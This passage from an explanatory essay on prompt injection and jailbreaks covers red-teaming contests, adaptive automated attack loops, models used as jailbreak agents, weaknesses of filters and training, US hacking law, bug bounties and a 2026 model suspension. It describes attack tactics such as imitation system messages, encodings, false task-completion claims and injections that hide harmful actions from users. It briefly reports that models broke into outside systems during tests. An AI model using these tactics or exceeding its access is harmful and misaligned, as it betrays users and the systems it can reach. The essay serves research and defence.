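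A second series of contests covers only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first, in which 464 people competed for $40,000. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. In one, text planted in a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

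| Contest | Attempts | Models | What counted as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | About 602,000 | 3 | The model output a set phrase or a hidden key | 7.7% on the practice page |
| Agent contest, spring 2025 | 1.8 million | 22 | The agent broke one of its rules | About 3.4% of attempts, or 12.7% of user sessions |
| Indirect injection contest, first round | 271,588 | 13 | In most scenarios, a harmful action and a reply that hid it | 3.2% of attempts |

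The tasks, the attackers and the standard of success all changed between contests, so the falling percentages don't show that models became safer. Attackers in the last contest also had unusual help, because they could read the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed.

Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. This supports the craft view, though a contestant can also get more successes by making more attempts. They also found that the success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the contest. It should have risen if contestants were learning rapidly and fallen if easy weaknesses were running out. Neither seems to have happened on a large scale, unless the two effects cancelled out.

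Repeated contests could provide better evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a first round in the last quarter of 2025 and further rounds in 2026, most recently in August. If the same people did well each time against models they had not seen before, their success would be hard to explain without lasting skill. To check this, the organizers would need to publish each contestant's results and number of attempts in every round.

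### What carries over to new models

A prompt can work on models it was not written for. The organizers selected 4,700 successful attacks from the spring 2025 contest and tried them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Models failed on 20 to 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours when tested with one attack for each, and most failed on nearly all of them when tested with ten. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones, and that models from the same developer shared weaknesses.

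An attack that works on one model may fail on another. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. But they also published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen model and failed on every closed model. They chose these attacks for being relatively safe to release, so the number doesn't show how often transfer fails. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would make the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are.

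A prompt that still works on the next model doesn't show that its writer's skill carries over, because anyone can copy the text. Skill matters when the prompt stops working and someone has to figure out how to change it. Some general ideas do seem to last long enough to be worth learning. Imitating the model's own reasoning was a common approach in spring 2025, and the same idea greatly raised success rates in tests that Ye and colleagues published in 2026.

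### People against programs

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of human and automated attacks. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

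The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, but Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the target. In their search method, a language model writes eight versions of an attack, a program tries them on the target, and a second model scores each result from 1 to 10. The program then shows some of the better attempts to the first model, which writes eight more. The program could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. Another method used the scores to retrain the attacking model. The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their text.

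People and the search program attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each, while the program succeeded on 20 (69 per cent). Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on about 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program.

The human score of 100 per cent counts a scenario as solved if any contestant solved it, so a large crowd of mediocre attackers could match it. If each of 100 contestants had a 5 per cent chance of solving a scenario, the chance that at least one would solve it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent. The program had one run at each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several fresh starts would have helped it. Comparing the program with individuals is fairer, but the best person led by about two scenarios, and people didn't spend equal effort on each scenario.

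In other ways the conditions favoured the program. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, while the program received the confidence scores of the filters it was trying to get past. Contestants also had to get the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's, and the program didn't. The comparison shows that a crowd beat one run of a 2025 program, but not that a skilled individual had much of an advantage over it.

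Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the program's successful attacks, which used encodings, other languages, imitation system messages and false claims that a task was finished. People had already tried all of these. People also had to check the program's work. In one test, an attacking program found that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, because models tend to echo repeated text, but the higher score was weak evidence of whether the defence worked.

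Other researchers have reduced the human attacker's part to writing a set of instructions. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models. An attacking model had ten turns of conversation with its target for each of 70 harmful requests. Three models graded the replies from 0 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if it received a 5, the grade for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

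The reported overall success rate was 97.14 per cent, or 68 of the 70 requests. This figure is also pooled, since a request counted if any pairing of attacker and target reached the top grade. The four attackers together succeeded on 2.86 per cent of requests against Claude 4 Sonnet, or two of the 70, and on 90 per cent against DeepSeek-V3. Success varied as much by attacker as by target. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90 per cent of requests against at least one target, and Qwen3 235B on about 13 per cent. Qwen3 often explained its plan in messages that the target could read, and sometimes stopped acting as the attacker and began defending against the jailbreak.

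When Hagendorff and colleagues put the same requests to the targets directly, no model gave a top-grade answer to more than 4.28 per cent of them. The conversations clearly made a difference, but the attacks used ten messages and the control used one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of extra turns. The attackers used flattery or tried to build rapport in about 85 per cent of cases. They added little to the tactics already in the researchers' instructions.

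The study had no human attackers, so it can't show whether the models were better at attacking than a skilled person. It suggests that a beginner with the right instructions could get past several models widely used in 2025. Only a year earlier, Yu and colleagues had let half of their participants use ChatGPT to help write prompts, and this made no significant difference to the participants' best results. The attacking model may not even need to be large. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes trained attacking models with about a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models.

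*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested a newer automated method. The strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced that September. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini Flash 3.6, which was protected by the defences Google supplies. The new method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries each, compared with 2 of 80 for an existing tool. Both totals are low, and the difference could be due to chance. These tests did not include human attackers, so Nasr and colleagues' result remains the better guide to how skilled people perform, although it describes the models of 2025.

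### What many attempts can achieve

One clear advantage of programs is that they can easily keep trying. Suppose each attempt to make the garden shop's chatbot write "slug" has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of another. By the same formula as for regenerated replies, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 500 has a 99 per cent chance. A developer may therefore report that only 1 per cent of attacks succeed against a model that a patient attacker will almost certainly beat.

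Real attempts aren't independent. If the shop sets the chatbot's temperature to zero, repeating a message will usually produce the same refusal. The 1 per cent may also be an average over very different requests. Suppose one forbidden request in ten has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each time, and the other nine can never succeed. A single attempt at a randomly chosen request still has a 1 per cent chance. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts at that request can succeed only if it is one of those that can work, so his overall chance is about 10 per cent instead of 63, and another 400 attempts would add almost nothing.

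The search program's results look more like this second case. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the program eventually broke 75 per cent of the scenarios, and half of those successes came within 58 queries. If all the scenarios had been equally weak, it should have broken half of the remaining ones with every further 58 queries, leaving fewer than one in 10,000 unbroken after 800 queries. A quarter were still unbroken at that point. Nasr and colleagues report that the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

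Attempts can also depend on one another, since an attacker who learns from refusals may raise his chances as he goes. If his chance of success is 1 per cent on each of the first 50 attempts and 5 per cent on each of the next 50, he has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Experienced attackers claim they can improve in this way, and adaptive programs do a version of it.

A rate limit slows all this down but doesn't make any single attempt less likely to work. HackAPrompt allowed 500 official submissions a day, which would hardly have slowed anyone. If the garden shop allowed each account ten messages a day, 100 attempts would take ten days, or one day for an attacker with ten accounts.

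Closing accounts after suspicious messages changes the odds more. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting the attacker banned for good. If *p* is his chance of success per attempt, the probability that he succeeds before he is banned is

*p* / [*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)].

This comes to about 17 per cent for an attacker with *p* at 1 per cent, and about 69 per cent for a more skilled attacker with *p* at 10 per cent. With unlimited attempts, both would almost certainly succeed. A ban therefore makes skill more valuable, because attackers who need many attempts are more likely to be banned before one works.

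Such limits do less against indirect injection. Someone who plans to send a malicious email to the shop's owner can first test it on his own copy of the same assistant, using harmless requests that are less likely to attract attention. The shop's system may then receive only the final version.

### Training and filters as defences

Besides architectural defences that restrict what an agent can do, developers mainly rely on training models against known attacks and on filters, also called classifiers. Nasr and colleagues tested both. A fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, but the search program succeeded 96 per cent of the time. They also tested four filters protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the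 time.

Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary company notices, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block real notices. Two of the filters already had this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of its ordinary tasks without a filter, but only 39 per cent with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. The owner of the garden shop might reasonably decide that an assistant that fails at most of its work isn't worth protecting. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can still stop careless attackers.

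In the contest, some defended models appeared weaker than undefended ones. On the same task, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, compared with 23.8 per cent when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Contestants may have reused texts that had worked on the undefended version, or the better contestants may have concentrated on the defended one. Either way, the success rate depends on the attackers as well as the defence.

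Some newer models resist attacks better, but resistance doesn't rise automatically with capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found little relationship between a model's resistance and its capability or release date. In the first indirect injection contest, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a highly capable model. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were among those attacked, helped write up the contest, but contestants saw the models only under random names.

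*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) gives a more recent comparison, using instructions planted in documents, which worked 10.7 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 per cent on the older GPT-4o and more than 83 per cent on three small open models. Four kinds of instruction worked on Claude Sonnet 5 between 0 and 5 per cent of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked much more often than the 10.7 per cent average. The five models differ in size and developer, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came with time. Running the same attacks on successive models from one developer would be a better test.

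FAR.AI's tests found no universal ready-made attack on two of the four leading models, and also showed differences between developers. Someone who copies old prompts now has little chance against the most resistant models. But a model that resists copied prompts can still fail against an attacker who adapts. GPT-5 Mini resisted every attack in the fixed set that Nasr and colleagues used, yet the search program eventually succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios.

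Developers can also use such programs, by collecting the attacks that work and training the model to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger collection produces a safer model. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

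The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen in training. They recorded the success rate of the most effective kind against each copy, which was 47.5 per cent for the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5 per cent for the other. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method. The copy trained on the larger collection was more vulnerable in three of the four comparisons.

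The test used only 40 tasks. In the main result, attackers hijacked one copy on 19 tasks and the other on 11. In the other three comparisons, the difference was only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B. So on these tasks, training on either collection seems to have made that model safer than no training. Because the collections came from different tools, the experiment doesn't show that adding more attacks to one collection would do harm.

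He and colleagues think the larger collection did worse partly because it repeated itself. Once an automated attacker finds a successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns a reward each time it reuses it. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. In the garden shop example, the developer might collect a thousand differently worded forged notices from head office and still leave the chatbot unprepared for a note from the accountant.

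Their own system, also called PIPETTE, rewards new techniques. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirects the agent. The program reduces these descriptions to a smaller set of recurring techniques, and another model judges how fully those techniques explain the next attack. It gives a score *E* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that they explain it completely. The attacking program then earns an extra reward of

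*s*(1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A reworded copy of an old trick earns almost nothing, however different it looks, while a working attack with a new technique earns close to 1. The program regularly updates its list of techniques, so a new one soon stops earning the extra reward.

If this works as intended, it automates part of what human attackers seemed best at, which was thinking of a different approach. The collections from PISmith and RL-Hammer soon stopped improving in coverage, as measured against a set of attacks that neither tool had been given, while PIPETTE's continued to improve. But language models made the judgements behind this measure, and an attack counts as new if it differs from what the program has already found, even if people thought of the same technique years ago.

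The safest models from this experiment came from PIPETTE, which also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ordinary training on attacks can make an agent too cautious to be useful. With one method, Llama's success on ordinary tasks fell from 40 per cent to about 15. After PIPETTE's training, Qwen3-4B finished 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 per cent. According to Zorz, ready-made attacks on the two small models worked less than half a per cent of the time on average. Attacks still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks when programs, without human help, revised the text over about 250 attempts.

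## Whether law, companies and the security profession treat it as hacking

People who think that prompt attacks are not hacking at all can say that the word makes an ordinary request sound like a break-in. On this view, a company's product gave an answer the company didn't want, and the company can improve the product. The customer who asked the garden shop's chatbot for a theatre scene typed his request into the message box the shop provided. He didn't use anyone else's account, guess a password or change anything on the shop's computers. At most he broke a usage policy, and all he got was an abusive letter that he could have written himself. If he sends it to his neighbour, the law on harassment applies just as it would to a letter in his own words.

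This argument works well for most jailbreaks, but not when the attacker gets at something that belongs to someone else. For example, strangers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, and a planted email can make an agent forward its owner's inbox. Other cases fall in between and are harder to judge, such as a customer getting a bot to recite its system prompt. Lawyers, companies and security engineers have differed on what counts as hacking.

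### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told an audience at the Tech Policy Lab that the film *WarGames* had helped to bring it about. Ronald Reagan and his cabinet watched the film, in which a young man breaks into a Defense Department computer and almost starts a nuclear war, and it apparently frightened them. Among other things, the Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. A person exceeds authorized access if he is allowed to use a computer but uses that access to obtain or alter information in it that he is "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

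Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, argues that prompt attacks break this law. He calls them all prompt injection, but most of his examples, such as instructions for building a bomb or hotwiring a car, are what other writers call jailbreaks. Developers restrict what their systems may generate, and an attacker's prompt leads the system to disregard those restrictions. In Kilovaty's view, this gives the attacker access to parts of the system that the developers did not authorize him to reach. He concludes that the attacker has exceeded his authorization, even though he was free to use the system.

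Taken literally, this would make many hobbyists offenders. Kilovaty therefore proposes ways to distinguish more serious manipulation from less serious manipulation, so that prosecutors would pursue only a limited set of harmful and dangerous attacks. In a shorter version for Lawfare, he accepts that some manipulation may be protected speech or security research, and contrasts it with attacks that produce ready-to-run malicious code.

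Kilovaty's argument is weakest on access. He describes the restrictions as "hard-coded", but a model's refusal is a tendency it learned in training. The model also doesn't store dangerous answers separately, because the same parameters produce abusive letters and gardening advice. His distinction between serious and trivial cases is sensible advice for prosecutors, but it has little to do with access. The clause he relies on depends on whether someone was entitled to the information, and it makes no exception for harmless information. A court that accepted his reading for malicious code would therefore find it hard to reject for a rude poem.

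### The test in Van Buren

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the phrase "exceeds authorized access" narrowly. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to see licence plate records and his reason for looking did not matter. Under this reading, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to him. The Court described this as asking whether the gates are up or down. It warned that the government's reading would cover "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work computer.

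A policy against abusive letters resembles the police department's rule because it limits what customers may do with a chatbot that is open to them. On the Court's reasoning, breaking such a rule isn't enough to count as hacking. Someone defending Kilovaty's view could answer that the gate is the model's refusal rather than the policy. But this would be an odd gate, because chance partly decides whether it opens. A model may refuse the same message nineteen times and answer it on the twentieth.

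In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate has to be part of the technology or can also be a term in a contract or policy. If written terms count, a clear ban on jailbreaking might matter after all.

A separate filter makes a better gate than a learned refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request, the software sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A user who tricks the classifier therefore gets Fable 5 to answer a request that would otherwise have gone to Opus 4.8. This fits Kilovaty's description of reaching an unauthorized portion of the system fairly well, though the user is still allowed to ask Fable 5 about almost anything else.

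The Act also fits better when the information existed before the attacker asked for it, which the abusive letter did not. The shop's system prompt is a stored text that the owner meant to keep confidential, and another customer's order history is in a database closed to the public. An attacker who extracts the order history has done something close to what the Court described, whether he used a stolen password or a carefully worded prompt.

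Indirect injection raises a different difficulty, because the stranger who hides an instruction in an email never logs in to anything. The recipient's assistant, which has her permission to read her mail, does the reading and sending. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that gaps in cybercrime law leave such attacks uncovered. Another part of the Act may cover some of them, because it doesn't require the sender to have gained access. It applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. A planted instruction to delete files fits that wording, but an instruction to forward a private message fits less well because the message stays in the inbox.

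Podcast notes on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, give the example of an employee who fears that his emails will be used against him in court. Every year he sends himself an attachment with an instruction for the lawyers' document software to delete all his messages. According to the notes, this probably does not violate the Act if he sends it from his work account to his own Gmail. Destroying evidence can still be a crime under other laws.

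In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) discuss incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. They ask whether a company could be liable under the Act when the intruder was an autonomous agent that nobody had told to break in. Intent is easier to identify with a planted instruction, because a person wrote it and wanted an agent to follow it.

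### Lawsuits and other countries

Lawyers in private practice worry more about business secrets than about instructions for making bombs. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, list trade secrets, employment and litigation as the main areas of risk. Millendorf, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, defines prompt injection as getting an AI to do something it isn't designed for or should be prevented from doing, and calls it "the same as all other hacking". This definition is close to Schneier's broad one and does little to establish what a court would punish.

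One lawsuit has brought courts closer to deciding whether prompt injection is hacking. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, under trade secret law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It alleged that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract the chatbot's system prompt, and that someone had used another person's medical credentials to get in. If the credentials claim is true, a court could find unauthorized access without ruling on the prompts. The complaint only sets out what OpenEvidence is willing to argue, and no court seems yet to have convicted anyone for a jailbreak alone.

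Other countries' laws leave similar gaps. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function in order to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The customer with the theatre scene caused a computer to perform a function, so the case again depends on what the shop had authorized. A European Union directive of 2013 requires member states to punish access without right when the offender infringes "a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. A classifier that blocks requests is probably a security measure, but whether a model's training to refuse requests is one would be a new question for a judge. The directive's exception for minor cases writes into law the leniency that Kilovaty wants American prosecutors to exercise by choice.

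The uncertainty matters most to people who attack models to report their weaknesses. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, begins with a March 2024 working paper in which 23 AI experts asked for legal and technical protection for good-faith testers. The experts blamed part of the problem on uncertainty about how laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act apply to systems like ChatGPT. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. This policy helps, but the department can change it, and it doesn't stop companies from suing testers or closing their accounts.

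### What companies want people to report

Many software companies pay outsiders who privately report flaws. The rules of these bug bounties show what a company considers a security problem. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and other complaints about what its models wrote. In October 2025 Google started a bounty for its AI products that covered attacks with a security effect, such as making an assistant take a harmful action or give away someone's data. Google also excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the products' feedback buttons.

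Under rules like Google's, the stranger's email that makes an assistant forward the owner's messages would qualify, but the theatre scene would not. This roughly matches the software security view.

Anthropic draws the line elsewhere. In mid-2026 it invited security researchers to use HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unlock cyberattack abilities. A leaked system prompt can be the subject of a lawsuit at another company, but Anthropic excludes techniques that get Claude to reveal its system prompts, on the grounds that they are not a cybersecurity risk and that "we even publish them ourselves".

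To rank the reports it receives, Anthropic has drafted a scale of Cyber Jailbreak Severity with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- On how many different targets or tasks does it work?
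- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the final level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even if the model behaved identically, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

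This is a measure of danger, which is awkward for the craft view. A technique that takes months of specialist work to discover scores lower than one that anybody can copy from a forum, and one that needs skilled prompting scores lower than one that works the first time. The attacks that other attackers would most admire may therefore rank below a plain request that happens to work. The measure is reasonable for a company deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't determine who deserves to be called a hacker.

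### Catalogues, jobs and certificates

Security engineers keep shared catalogues of weaknesses so that everyone uses the same name for the same problem. Besides OWASP's list, prompt attacks appear in two catalogues maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organization. ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems, has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking. CWE, which covers types of software weakness, has an entry numbered 1427 for applications that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. This is close to Willison's original definition of prompt injection. The entry describes a fault in how an application was built, so it doesn't fit a user who talks a model out of a refusal.

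Individual injection flaws can also receive a number in the public register of software vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email extract company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, became CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025. Microsoft could fix it and announce the fix. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way. Anthropic points out that engineers generally find and patch software vulnerabilities more easily than jailbreaks, and that they have an agreed system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities. Developers have no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have none for deciding when to step in.

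The work has also become a paid job. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, its own teams, the US and British governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the release. Learn Prompting, which publishes teaching material on the subject, sells a certificate in AI red teaming. Because the seller also teaches the subject, the certificate is better evidence of demand for the skill than of an agreed standard for it.

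Customs about disclosure are more settled. Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI privately in 2022 and waited months before publishing, as researchers commonly do with software flaws. Anthropic's scale reflects the same custom: a jailbreak scores zero on the fourth question if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The company is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels day and night.

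### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government treated a jailbreak as a matter of national security. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards.

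Researchers at Amazon then prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave the government's side in a post quoted in ANI's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused".

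On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and The Straits Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick gave no reason for the order, but he cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everybody.

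The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites one unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Sacks's post confirms that the jailbreak was a reason, but Just Security notes that the government did not publish the order or its legal basis.

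Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but others can check this result by running the same test. Sacks replied that neither the government nor the partner who reported the jailbreak shared Anthropic's view. He also found it hard to understand how a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could call a way of unlocking it "not serious". His objection would be strong if the technique had unlocked the model's most dangerous abilities, but Anthropic's tests suggest that it unlocked only abilities that weaker models already had.

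Katie Moussouris had denied that the Amazon technique was a bypass of any kind. Anthropic's later account supports her view of the danger, but not quite her claim that nothing was bypassed. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this the safety margin, and it made the margin unusually wide for Fable 5. By the company's account, the Amazon technique got an answer that fell inside this margin. It was therefore a jailbreak, because the developer had meant to withhold the answer, though only as a precaution.

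Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, quotes a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick said the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks". Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to notify it of significant jailbreaks.

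Legal scholars disputed whether export law was the right tool. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He also suggested that an individual model answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. A Harvard Law Review essay objected that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and identified no such answers or items. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out", since it barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from their own research.

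The order also put the company whose safeguard had failed at risk of penalties, whereas under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act the person who gets past a safeguard risks prosecution. Sacks praised the people who got past this one as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. The White House asked OpenAI that month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, but Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, attributes that request to the model's advanced capabilities and mentions no jailbreak.
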